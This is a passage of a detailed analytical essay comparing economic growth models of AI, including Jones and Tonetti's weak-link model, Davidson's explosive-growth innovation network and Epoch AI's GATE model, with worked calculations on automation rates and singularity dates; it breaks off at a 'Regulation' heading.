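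A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) attributes this to the work that computers still leave to people. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but somebody has to decide which matrix to invert. Economists also call this idea the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

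In the model, output depends on a fixed list of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) between them below 1. Suppose a restaurant has two tasks, cooking and serving, which each account for half its costs, and σ is 0.5. If a machine doubles the amount of cooking while serving stays the same, output rises by a third. With ten times as much cooking, output rises by 82%, and as cooking increases without limit, output approaches double its original level.

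Aghion and colleagues built this limit into their 2019 models of AI and connected it to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slowly improving activities to take up a growing share of the economy as everything else gets cheaper. They chose in advance how the share of automated tasks would change over time, whereas Jones and Tonetti let firms choose the cheaper of a person or a machine for each task.

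### What perfect software would add

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti work out how much AI could add by perfecting one part of today's economy. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and that nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The model calculates output from a sum in which each task's quantity is raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. Under competition, a task's share of this sum equals its share of costs, s. When σ is below 1, the power is negative, so a task done in infinite quantity adds zero to the sum. The other tasks still contribute 1 − s of the old sum, and raising this to the power σ/(σ − 1) to convert it back into output gives the formula.

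Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, makes up a third, which is half of all labour income.

| What becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive tasks (s = 1/3) | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
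| Half of all inputs (s = 1/2) | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

(Jones and Tonetti print 18% for cognitive tasks at σ = 0.3, a slight rounding error.)

Most of these gains are tiny compared with those from a growth explosion. Ten years of 30% growth would leave output ten times as high as ten years of 3% growth. By the formula, AI would have to perfect 90% of the economy to produce a gain that large if σ is 0.5, and 99.6% if σ is 0.3.

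However, this calculation understates the gain that its own model allows, because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the programmers and accountants whom AI replaced stopped working. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, perfecting cognitive work would raise output by 48% rather than 19% at σ = 0.3, and would double it at σ = 0.5. Retraining takes years, so the gain in the first decade would probably fall between the two estimates.

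The formula also doesn't specify how long the gain takes to arrive. A 50% gain adds about four percentage points a year to growth if it arrives over ten years, but little more than one point if it takes thirty. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats the estimate in Jones's essay that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19%, which is the figure for σ = 0.2. The blog's author, who is managing editor of the journal that published the essay, adds that such changes would take a few decades. The effect is modest because of this assumption about speed, which does not come from the formula.

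Jones supports the premise with historical examples. In slides from May 2026, Jones writes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and gives self-driving cars as a continuing example of slow change, more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for them in 2005. Jones still predicts in the same slides that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Jones also warns that weak links could bring harm sooner than benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain.

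### How automation and ideas feed each other

In the full model, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. The returns to research effort (λ) are 1, and research difficulty (β) is 3, close to the value Almeida and colleagues used for the whole US economy. New ideas improve machines at every task and improve people a little. In the March version, 1% more ideas makes machines 4.1% more productive and people 0.5% more productive. When a machine can do a task more cheaply than a person, firms automate it. This starts what Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel, in which output rises, research spending rises with it, and the resulting ideas make machines cheaper still.

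Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the machine and the person cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that between 1950 and 2023, machines in American private business got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the sector would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth, even with machines improving just as fast.

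People also gain from automation, because they can concentrate on fewer tasks. If the shares of income going to capital and labour stay constant, income per person grows at roughly

0.5% + x/(1 − σ)

where 0.5% is the rate at which people themselves improve and x is the automation rate. With x at 1.7%, the historical average, and σ at 0.3, this comes to 2.9%. (The simulations start lower, mainly because they subtract a residual that fades over time.)

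Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. It explodes if they can do all of them, but ends up at 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks always need people. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, which lies between these cases, the human share shrinks towards zero but never gets there, and the outcome depends on the feedback strength (Φ). In the simulation based on past automation, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so the choice between them hardly matters for anyone alive today.

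If people permanently keep 3% of tasks, explosive growth can't continue forever, but it could still last a decade. By the paper's estimates, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines became infinitely good at everything else and the whole workforce moved to the last 3%, the model's income per person would be about 18 times as high at σ = 0.3, equivalent to eleven years of 30% growth.

### Two futures in the March version

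The March version (0.4) contains two calibrations. In one, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, AI breaks with that pattern, and every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

If past trends continue, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to just 2.5% by 2075. Jones and Tonetti write that income in 2060 is 13% above the level that steady 2% growth would have produced. But the paper's growth rates imply a gap of about 6% in 2060 that reaches 13% only in 2075, so the acceleration is even slower than the text suggests.

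The long run looks very different. Φ is 0.95 in this calibration, and with population growth of 1% a year that puts steady growth at 19% a year, centuries from now. This result is extremely sensitive. At a Φ of 0.90 the long-run rate is 9%, at 0.97 it is 32%, and from 1 upwards growth explodes. Φ depends partly on the share of income that goes to capital, which the model expects to settle at about 36%. At 38%, Φ would pass 1. The actual share in 2023 was 42%. (The paper's parameter table also seems to have two values swapped. As printed, they would give a Φ of 1.13 and an eventual explosion.)

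If machines improve at the computer industry's pace, Φ is 2.06. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti stress that this is slow for such an extreme assumption.

However, the run starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. Machines account for about 37% of costs in the model, so making them all improve nearly six points faster immediately adds about two points to growth, a jump that didn't happen in the real economy. The singularity date depends heavily on the starting rate. With Φ at 2.06, the simple blow-up formula gives 23 years to the singularity if growth starts at 4.2%, but 47 years if it starts at 2%. The simulation itself takes about 40 years, because the formula leaves out much of the model. The dates near 2060 therefore apply to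 an economy that was already growing much faster than the real one in 2020.

### What changed between January and May

Jones and Tonetti warned in January that their numbers were likely to change. Their paper, then at version 0.3, had a single calibration based on past automation, with σ at 0.5 and Φ at 1.40. Growth eventually exploded in that calibration, but the simple formula in their slides from the same month put infinite income 178 years away. Jones was still presenting these results in February. By the end of March, Jones and Tonetti had lowered σ to 0.3, and growth no longer exploded in the baseline.

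The current version, 0.5, dates from May. In the simulations Jones presented that month, the fast case is called "Moore's Law Everywhere". Peter McCluskey writes on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that the new σ is 0.2. The table shows growth in income per person in each baseline.

| Version and calibration | σ | At the start (2020) | In 2040 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, past patterns | 0.5 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 4.3% in 2100, then an explosion |
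| March, past patterns | 0.3 | 2.0% | At most 2.2% | 2.9% in 2100, eventually 19% |
| May, past patterns | 0.2 | 2.0% | At most 2.3% | 3.0% by 2100 |
| March, computer industry | 0.3 | 4.2% | 9.6% | Infinite income around 2060 |
| May, Moore's Law Everywhere | 0.2 | 4.7% | 13.0% | Passes 30% around 2048 |

The date of 2048 comes from fitting the simple blow-up curve to Jones's figures for growth in 2040 and income in 2050. The same method applied to the March figures gives growth above 30% from about 2054 and infinite income in 2060, which matches the paper's own date. Two months of revision therefore moved the date when growth passes 30% roughly six years earlier. Both the new run and the earlier one start in 2020 at a growth rate the economy never reached. An economy that joined the new path at the end of 2026 would pass 30% in the mid-2050s.

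A lower σ should slow growth because it makes each weak link limit output more. But growth is faster in the May runs than in the March runs, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs too.

Growth starts slowly in every version. In the January version, income was 4% above the starting trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. The gain was smaller in the March version and slightly larger in May than in March. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method almost guarantees a slow start. The past-pattern runs all start near the historical growth rate, and in the January and March versions the stock of ideas grows by 1% a year and is held back by a β of 3. Under those conditions, growth cannot change quickly, whatever the value of σ.

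The January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper included one run that relaxed these assumptions. In it, AI gives research productivity a one-time 25% boost, in addition to the automation already in the model. After 20 years, income is 22% above the old trend, compared with 4% without the boost, and annual growth over that period is about one percentage point higher. Jones and Tonetti called the 25% somewhat arbitrary and left the run out of the March version. It is still the best evidence from their own model that the slow start depends on research not becoming much more productive.

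The long-run outcome changed, and so did the estimate of how much past growth came from automation. In January, the estimate was that private business would have lost 134% of its productivity growth if automation had been frozen in 1950, meaning that productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, puts automation's contribution to growth at around half. By March, the estimate for private business was at least 87%. For individual industries, it ranged from 20% in computers to 57% in motor vehicles.

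### An automation rate from ChatGPT

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to work through the historical literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They first asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could do in principle and which already existed around 1950. Then they asked what percentage of each task machines had taken over in various years, and averaged the answers without weighting them. (The published prompt for the car industry tells ChatGPT to consider the fraction of farms that have automated the task, evidently a leftover from the prompt for agriculture.)

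According to the answers, the automated share for private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The human share therefore shrank by about 1.7% a year, which is the automation rate used in the main calibration. The computer industry's rate was 4.2% a year.

In January, Jones and Tonetti called this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They checked it against Google's Gemini, and in March they still planned to repeat the exercise many times to measure the uncertainty. The need for that is easy to show with an approximation from the March paper:

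Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

If ChatGPT's estimate of the automated share in 2023 had been 75% instead of 81%, the automation rate would be 1.35%, Φ would be about 0.8, and long-run growth would be roughly 4% a year. If the estimate had been 85%, Φ would be 1.14 and growth would eventually explode. Few historians could say with confidence which of these shares is right.

Jones and Tonetti tested the effect of a larger error by halving the automation rate. In the March version, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people in private business then falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, so it no longer shows that machines improved much faster. In the January slides, where σ was 0.5, halving the rate cuts automation's contribution to past productivity growth from 134% to 45%.

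They did not rerun the simulations with the halved rate. Under the approximation, Φ falls to about 0.57 in the past-pattern calibration, and long-run growth drops from 19% a year to 1.3%. With computer-industry machines, Φ falls from about 2 to 1.1, and growth still explodes, but much later.

None of this makes an explosion imminent if automation continues at close to its past rate. By the simple formula, an economy that starts from 2% growth takes about 350 years to reach the singularity, even with a Φ of 1.14. The uncertainty about ChatGPT's answers affects forecasts for later centuries much more than forecasts for the next ten years. The near future depends on whether AI will raise the automation rate well above anything in the record, which we can't determine from estimates of the past rate.

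### Research that goes after the bottlenecks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds the model a reasonable measure of past automation but doubts it will change any AI optimist's mind. Nothing in the model is specific to AI, and a growth economist ten years ago would have recognised all its parts.

One of Coey's complaints is that new ideas in the model improve machines by the same percentage at every task. Real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are largest. Jones's slides support this premise, since they describe weak links as the scarce tasks that earn high returns. The calibration already captures some of this effect, because inventors were trying to replace expensive labour throughout the period the data cover. Jones and Tonetti even assume that the tasks firms automate use, on average, at least as much labour as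 those they leave to people. But the simulation fixes in advance how hard each task is for machines relative to the others, so a rush of investment into robot hands, for instance, could not make manual work easier to automate relative to other tasks.

Coey also objects that the model has one stock of ideas, with no separate stock for AI. The model therefore leaves out the way better algorithms help to find still better ones. Research benefits from automation only as fast as the whole economy does, because ideas in the model are made from ordinary output. In the model, an AI laboratory is exactly as hard to automate as a hospital or a building site. This assumption may slow growth as much as σ does, and anyone who expects AI research to be among the first jobs automated will reject it. Jones replies that research has weak links too, such as deciding which hypothesis to test.

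The March version came out 18 days after Coey's post and answers part of it. Its fast calibration assumes that every machine improves as fast as computers do, which is a generous assumption about AI. The model still leaves out self-improving algorithms and doesn't explain why machines would start to improve so quickly.

AI could also change the parameters that the model takes from the past. Coey suggests that AI may lower β and raise λ, the two effects that Almeida and colleagues modelled. In the March calibration, Φ is 0.95, just below the threshold. Because Φ is proportional to λ/β, lowering β from 3 to 2 would raise it to 1.43, and raising λ from 1 to 1.05 would bring it to the threshold. As with the other long-run results, neither change would produce an explosion soon by itself.

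Adding digital workers to the model, as a separate kind of labour that people can build, weakens the argument less than it seems to. Machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task where they are cheaper, and the economy can build more of them. A digital worker differs from such a machine only if it can do tasks that only people can do in the model. Digital workers could plausibly do the cognitive tasks, but the remaining physical tasks would then limit the gain, as the earlier calculation for cognitive work shows.

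Coey's last proposal is to change the model so that people and machines can do a task together. In the current model, better computers don't make people any better at the tasks left to them, which is hard to reconcile with how people now use AI. Joint work would speed up the bottleneck tasks, but the size of the speedup would depend on the person's part, which could itself become a weak link. Coey concedes that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

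### Robots that can do the remaining work

McCluskey heard Jones speak at Manifest, a forecasting event, and published a reply on Bayesian Investor in July 2026. Growth is 13% in 2040 in Jones's fastest model run, but McCluskey expects at least 30% by then. He expects faster growth because he thinks general-purpose robots able to work as well as a typical person will arrive around the end of this decade, and that tasks left to people will then no longer hold back growth.

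The model itself allows for that outcome, in the explosive case where machines eventually do every task. McCluskey differs from Jones and Tonetti on the automation rate. Under the growth formula, for output to grow 30% a year with 1% population growth, machines would have to take over about 20% of the remaining human tasks every year if σ is 0.3, and 14% if σ is 0.5. The historical rate is 1.7%, and even in the computer industry it was only 4.2%. The machines would also have to become cheap and plentiful fast enough to do the work.

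McCluskey attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low σ, but in the formula, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 at the historical automation rate lifts growth only from 2.6% to 3.9%. A low σ does make an explosion harder to reach, but if automation continued at its past rate, there would be no explosion for a very long time even with a higher σ. This supports McCluskey's decision to argue about the arrival of robots instead.

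The evidence for that arrival is weaker. McCluskey expects AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks to be followed by progress on physical tasks, arguing that robot software now mainly needs more computing power and data, and that the hardware problems are ordinary engineering. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks the economy needs to grow.

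Jones uses radiologists as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training them because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more, because the job involves much besides reading scans. This is good evidence that automating one task need not end a job. It is weaker evidence about robots that can do all of a job's tasks, and Jones accepts that wages fall in that case, as with Uber drivers. The long wait for self-driving cars is a stronger objection to McCluskey's view, since driving is one physical skill and has had two decades of heavy investment. However, most of those years came before AI systems that transfer what they learn from one task to another. McCluskey also objects that the paper's data are too old. They end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they could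 hardly show a recent break in the trend.

Even with capable robots, σ would matter. McCluskey expects weak links after 2030 to be things like energy, and Conversable Economist makes a similar point about land and natural resources, which AI cannot create. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves these out. Its only inputs are labour and machines, and the economy can always turn more output into machines. Once people are no longer necessary, nothing scarce is left, so growth explodes. The model is therefore probably too optimistic about growth in a world of general-purpose robots, although Jones and Tonetti built it to show why growth would be slow.

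## The argument that automating AI research could bring an explosion soon

Davidson's 2021 case for explosive growth centred on the possibility that machines will eventually do every task, which makes growth explode in Jones and Tonetti's model. A modern economy can turn its output into more machines, buildings and research, but not into more workers, the only major input with this limitation. If AI could do people's work, firms could buy labour in the form of chips and electricity, which would restore the old loop in which more output led to more workers and so to more ideas.

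That argument was about this century rather than this decade. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance by 2100 if developers build sufficiently advanced AI. The case for an early explosion depends on a claim from later work that automating far less than the whole economy could be enough, as long as the automated part includes the research that improves AI.

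### Growth from workers that firms can buy

Workers of this kind could bring explosive growth even if research stood still. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, technology never improves. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on ordinary capital and on digital workers that cost c dollars each. Their result amounts to

growth ≈ 30% × (s / 0.2) × ($15,000 / c)^0.7

where 0.7 is labour's weight in production. The $15,000 is the cost of enough hardware and electricity to match a human brain, which they assume performs 10^15 operations a second. A savings rate of 20%, which Western countries have often reached, is then just enough for growth of 30% a year. Robin Hanson had found something similar in 2001, with growth of 4.3% a year before machines can replace workers widely and around 40% afterwards, about the rate at which computing capacity was improving.

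Small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. If matching a brain takes ten times as many operations, which is within the range of published estimates, growth is only 6%. On its own, adding a $100,000 industrial robot for every digital worker, which Erdil and Besiroglu leave out, lowers growth to 7%. If equipment wears out at 30% a year, the economy has to save 40% of its output instead of 20%. However, they also cite hardware prices halving about every two and a half years, and ten years of that would raise the 6% to about 42%. The calculation therefore supports explosive growth some time after AI can replace workers, but it doesn't establish that growth would be explosive from the start.

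Growth could also pass 30% for a while without any lasting feedback, because many tasks are automated at once. If people keep a share h of tasks and all move to those tasks, while machines do the rest in unlimited quantity, output rises by a factor of (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)). With 10% of tasks left to people and σ at 0.5, output is 100 times as high. Even with σ at 0.2, the value McCluskey attributes to Jones's latest simulations, output is 18 times as high. An 18-fold rise over ten years is growth of 33% a year.

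Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of their arguments, mainly because the supply of machine workers would be limited. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, against a human labour force of about 3.6 billion. The formula also doesn't specify how long the gain would take. If the same 18-fold gain were spread over fifty years, it would add about six percentage points to annual growth.

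### Research sectors that speed each other up

Jones's formula has a single stock of ideas, whereas Davidson and colleagues split research into sectors that help one another, which they call an innovation network. Better algorithms make each AI system more productive, better chips let the same money run more AI systems, and general research raises productivity in the rest of the economy. In the technological feedback loop, once AI does part of the research in each sector, progress in one sector enlarges the research workforce in all of them. In the economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers, who produce more output and more research.

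Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns to research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in a plain-language summary, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that whether this happens depends on only three things: labour's share of income, how fast returns diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold for an explosion is 13%. Automating 8% of tasks is enough to double long-run growth.

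A simplified version of the model shows why the threshold is so low. Suppose that AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and that σ is 1, as in the calculation behind the 13%. The number of AI workers equals software efficiency times chip efficiency times spending on chips. Now add 1% more AI workers. The effective workforce in every sector grows by f × 1%, and after all the consequences have worked through, the gains are:

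| What improves | Long-run gain from 1% more AI workers |
|---|---|
| Chip efficiency | 5.20 × f % |
| Software efficiency | 1.25 × f % |
| Output, through the AI workers' own production | 1.00 × f % |
| Output, through general research | 0.49 × f % |
| Resulting number of AI workers | 7.94 × f % |

The first two numbers are the ratios of λ to β for chips and software in *GATE* (2025), a paper on another growth model. The 0.49 is Erdil and Besiroglu's ratio of 0.32 for the whole economy, divided by a labour share of 65%. Dividing by the labour share accounts for the extra capital that a more productive economy accumulates.

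When AI does 10% of tasks, 79% of the initial increase in AI workers comes back after one trip round the loops. At 12.6% all of it comes back, and at 15% the return is 119%. Growth then feeds on itself without limit. With population growth of 1% a year, long-run growth in output is:

| Share of tasks that AI does (f) | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 8% | 3.8% |
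| 10% | 6.5% |
| 12% | 28% |
| 13% | Explodes |

The threshold in this version is within half a percentage point of the published figure, although doubling growth takes slightly less automation (7% instead of 8%). The threshold would rise to 15.5% without the economic loop and to 67% without progress in chips and software.

In the first table, AI that did a fifth of chip research would be enough for an explosion even if it did nothing else, whereas AI that did only software research would have to do 80% of it. Automating a task in chip research contributes five times as much toward an explosion as automating one in the production of goods, and about ten times as much in Davidson and colleagues' own calibration. This advantage depends on chips continuing to improve as easily as they did in the past.

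Automating general research could not cause an explosion by itself, because even if AI did all of it, only 49% of the initial boost would come back. This is consistent with the survey by Trammell and Korinek, who find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically in almost any model, while automating research speeds up the change but may not cause it alone.

### Why 13% is a higher bar than it sounds

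When σ is 1, each task keeps a fixed share of total costs. AI workers who did 13% of all work would therefore earn 13% of what labour earns today. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the world's labour income at around $50 trillion a year, so the AI workers' share would be $6.5 trillion a year. *GATE* estimates that the big AI firms spent about $200 billion on computing in 2024. In money terms, the 13% threshold is more than thirty times that amount.

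The 13% threshold also holds only if there are no weak links. If σ is below 1, AI workers lose value as they multiply, because the tasks they do become abundant and the others don't. Suppose AI does 20% of tasks, σ is 0.5, and AI does ten times as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs. An extra 1% of AI workers then raises the effective workforce by only 0.024%, compared with 0.2% when σ is 1. This puts the economy far below the threshold, even though AI does more than 13% of tasks. AI would have to do 59% of tasks to reach it.

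Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important and call the effect "endogenous dampening". They reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to make up for the falling value of the old ones. This is mathematically correct, but whether growth explodes then depends on the automation rate, which is an input to the model.

### The six-year simulation

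The simulation with a singularity within six years assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simplified version, an initial increase in AI workers then leads to a further increase 158% as large. Software contributes 125 points and the 5% elsewhere contributes 33. Those 33 points matter if the returns to software research are uncertain, because they reduce the ratio of λ to β that software has to exceed for an explosion. The threshold is 1 with no automation outside software and 0.67 with 5%.

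A short calculation gives a date similar to theirs. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen by two thirds a year, so software efficiency triples annually. If AI then took over all software research while the supply of chips stayed fixed, the blow-up formula would put the singularity 4.6 years away, with λ at 1 and β at 0.8 (the ratio of 1.25).

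The same ratio can give a much later date. *GATE* bases its software figures on a λ of 0.4, measured on the chess program Stockfish, and a β of 0.32. With these values, the singularity is 11.4 years away. The ratio of λ to β decides whether software explodes in this calculation, but the date also depends on how large λ and β are.

Either way, the acceleration is slow at first. Under the blow-up formula, the growth rate of software only doubles in the first half of the waiting time, and it reaches ten times its starting value when 90% of the time has passed. World output responds later still. If AI does 5% of the work of producing goods, the number of AI workers has to multiply about 190-fold within a year to raise output by 30% directly, even if other capital keeps pace. An economy on this path would look ordinary until shortly before the blow-up. Davidson and colleagues add that if the feedback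 is only just above its threshold, many decades can pass before output becomes infinite.

The simulation's result also depends on software improving far beyond its present level. *GATE* sets a ceiling, by default 10,000 times the efficiency of early 2025. If software reached that ceiling and AI still did only 5% of the work elsewhere, output in the simplified version would eventually be 2.8 times as high as without AI. That would be an enormous gain, but it would not bring growth of 30% a year if it took ten years or more. An explosion in output therefore requires either a much higher ceiling or the spread of AI to many more tasks. The spread is plausible, since AI systems thousands of times more efficient could presumably do more than 5% of other work, but the six-year result doesn't show how quickly it would happen.

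### GATE: from computing power to output

The GATE model comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. The chips and algorithms together determine "effective compute", the number of computer operations available each year, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. Some of this compute trains larger AI systems, which can do more kinds of work, and the rest runs AI workers. These workers raise output, and part of the extra output funds the next round of investment.

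The automated share of tasks starts at 10%. It begins to rise once training compute passes a threshold, after which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do every task. An imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses the level of world investment that maximises the value of consumption over time.

GATE's loop can also produce explosive growth, but AI doesn't automate research in the model. Instead, spending improves chips and algorithms, while technology outside AI stays fixed. All the extra growth comes from more workers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with fixed technology. GATE's results therefore support the idea that AI labour could transform growth, but they don't test whether automating AI research would do so.

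With the default settings, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year only when AI can do 50–70% of them. The default σ of 0.61 explains much of this. If AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited quantity and people moved to the others, the economy's effective labour force would become 2.5 times as large, which is an increase of 20% a year if spread over five years. With a σ of 0.2, it would become only 1.6 times as large, an increase of 9% a year. Potlogea and Ho report that even much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration.

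In the model's default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider "far too aggressive to be plausible". Epoch AI added three options to slow growth. In the first, developers invest less because they capture only part of the benefit of their research. In the second, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. The third stops workers from moving out of automated tasks. Even with all three switched on, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive around the time AI can do all of them.

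These are fairly severe tests. In reality some workers would move, and Epoch AI notes in the model's documentation that the option for underinvestment also makes the research less productive, which exaggerates the slowdown. But the options don't cover the model's most obvious gaps. GATE has no robots and assumes software alone can do physical work. It also leaves out shortages of training data, the time firms need to adopt new technology, competition between AI companies, and legal limits on what AI may do. Some of the effects it omits would speed up growth, especially AI's effect on research and on technology in general.

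Investment in AI is far higher in GATE than in the actual economy. The model's planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Limiting developers' earnings and making investors uncertain lowers that share only to about 15%. Epoch AI calls such predictions unrealistic and blames them partly on the missing robots. Potlogea and Ho also take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit that investors may see flaws in the model that the two of them have missed. That admission deserves more weight than they give it, because people with money at stake declined an investment that is hugely profitable in the model, and none of the options Epoch AI tried explains why.

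Without that spending, the forecast for 2027 no longer applies. If the forecast fails, that would not prove the model wrong about how automation affects output, because the model reached 23% growth by assuming investments that nobody made. But without those investments, GATE's default dates are useless as a timetable.

### The dates that go into the models

GATE's timing depends heavily on the amount of training compute needed for AI to do every task. The default is 10^36.5 operations, about 60 billion times as much as the largest training run at the start of 2025. Epoch AI took this default from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated it from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Users can choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41.

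The effect on the date is easy to work out if one ignores the planner and extends past trends. The sources cited in *GATE* imply that effective compute for the largest training run grows about eightfold a year. Running a finished system for longer can replace a factor of about 300 in training. Full automation then arrives on these dates:

| Training compute needed to automate all tasks | Year of full automation |
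|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2030 |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 2034 |
| 10^41 | 2039 |

The first two dates would make an explosion imminent, or nearly so, if output rose soon afterwards, but the last would not. GATE also accounts for higher output paying for more compute, which can bring the date forward, but it can't be used to determine how much compute is enough.

Davidson and colleagues' simulation avoids the problem by starting with software research already automated, and Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations start with AI that can already widely replace workers. None of these models can predict when its starting point will arrive.

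The models also share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. GATE's estimate of returns in chip research comes from an earlier model by Davidson. GATE also uses that model's way of describing how gradually automation sets in, but with its own value. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review at Epoch AI, which later built GATE.

"Automating AI research" is ambiguous, and the predicted date depends on how it is interpreted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes ordinary feedback, which most technologies have, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more people or chips from outside. AI that helps programmers work faster is an example of ordinary feedback. The six-year simulation requires something much closer to self-sustaining acceleration, which a shortage of human judgement, computing power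 or data could prevent.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* raises a related objection to the usual equation for research. If only the total amount of effort matters, then enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. The paper finds this implausible, and separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does on them. More copies of an AI system then help only with tasks it can already do. A company could run millions of AI researchers and still lack one that can choose a promising research direction, so counting AI workers would give too early a date for full automation.

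### Can growth theory be stretched this far?

All these models describe an economy that has never existed, and growth theory may not be reliable for such an economy. Theories in which ideas come from research effort give a secondary role to institutions, such as property rights and stable government, which some economists consider the deeper cause of growth. If those economists are right, a country with a billion extra AI researchers might gain much less than these models predict.

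Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this is a reason for less confidence, but they defend the theory by pointing out that it fits three broad facts. Economic growth accelerated while technology limited the size of the population, it stopped accelerating as population growth slowed in the 20th century, and over the long run it has never been much faster than the fastest population growth, about 3% a year. The first fact matters most for AI, and it rests on disputed estimates of output in the distant past. The other two show that economic growth slows or stays low when workforce growth does, which is only indirect evidence of what would happen if the workforce suddenly grew by 30% a year.

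Their better reply is that the calculation with digital workers and fixed technology assumes only that doubling an economy's workers and capital about doubles its output, so it doesn't need a theory of ideas. That assumption has far more support than any theory of ideas, though not for growth this fast. The fastest growth in East Asia during the 20th century was around 12% a year, in countries that could copy technology and buy machines from richer ones. Growth of 30% for the whole world would be two and a half times as fast, and there would be no richer economies to copy.

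Lack of precedent is a reason to doubt any confident forecast, including one that growth will stay near 3% after AI can replace workers. Potlogea and Ho draw this conclusion from GATE, and they reject near-certainty either way about explosive growth this century. That is a reasonable position on whether growth could explode, but it doesn't settle whether it will in the next ten years.

### Land, energy and chip factories

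AI can multiply workers but not land, and other inputs such as energy and minerals take time to expand. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for an explosion requires an exponent on capital above 0.68, so fixed inputs would have to account for at least 32% of production to prevent one. GATE leaves fixed inputs out by default and lets users raise their weight up to 30%, just under the 32% needed.

This may understate physical limits, because the condition assumes that other inputs can replace land and energy fairly easily. If they can't, a shortage of land or energy could hold back the whole economy, even if that input makes up only a small share of costs today. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise this objection seldom calculate how much growth the limits would still allow. The complaint is fair, but without that calculation the question remains open for both sides.

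For an explosion within ten years, the speed of construction matters more than the ultimate limits. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which averaged 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. A six-year explosion leaves time for only three or four rounds of building, each using chips from the last. The fastest scenarios therefore rely on software, which can improve without new factories. *GATE* includes steeply rising costs for expanding chip production quickly, but says that these don't fully capture limits on electricity supply and advanced manufacturing.

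### Regulation

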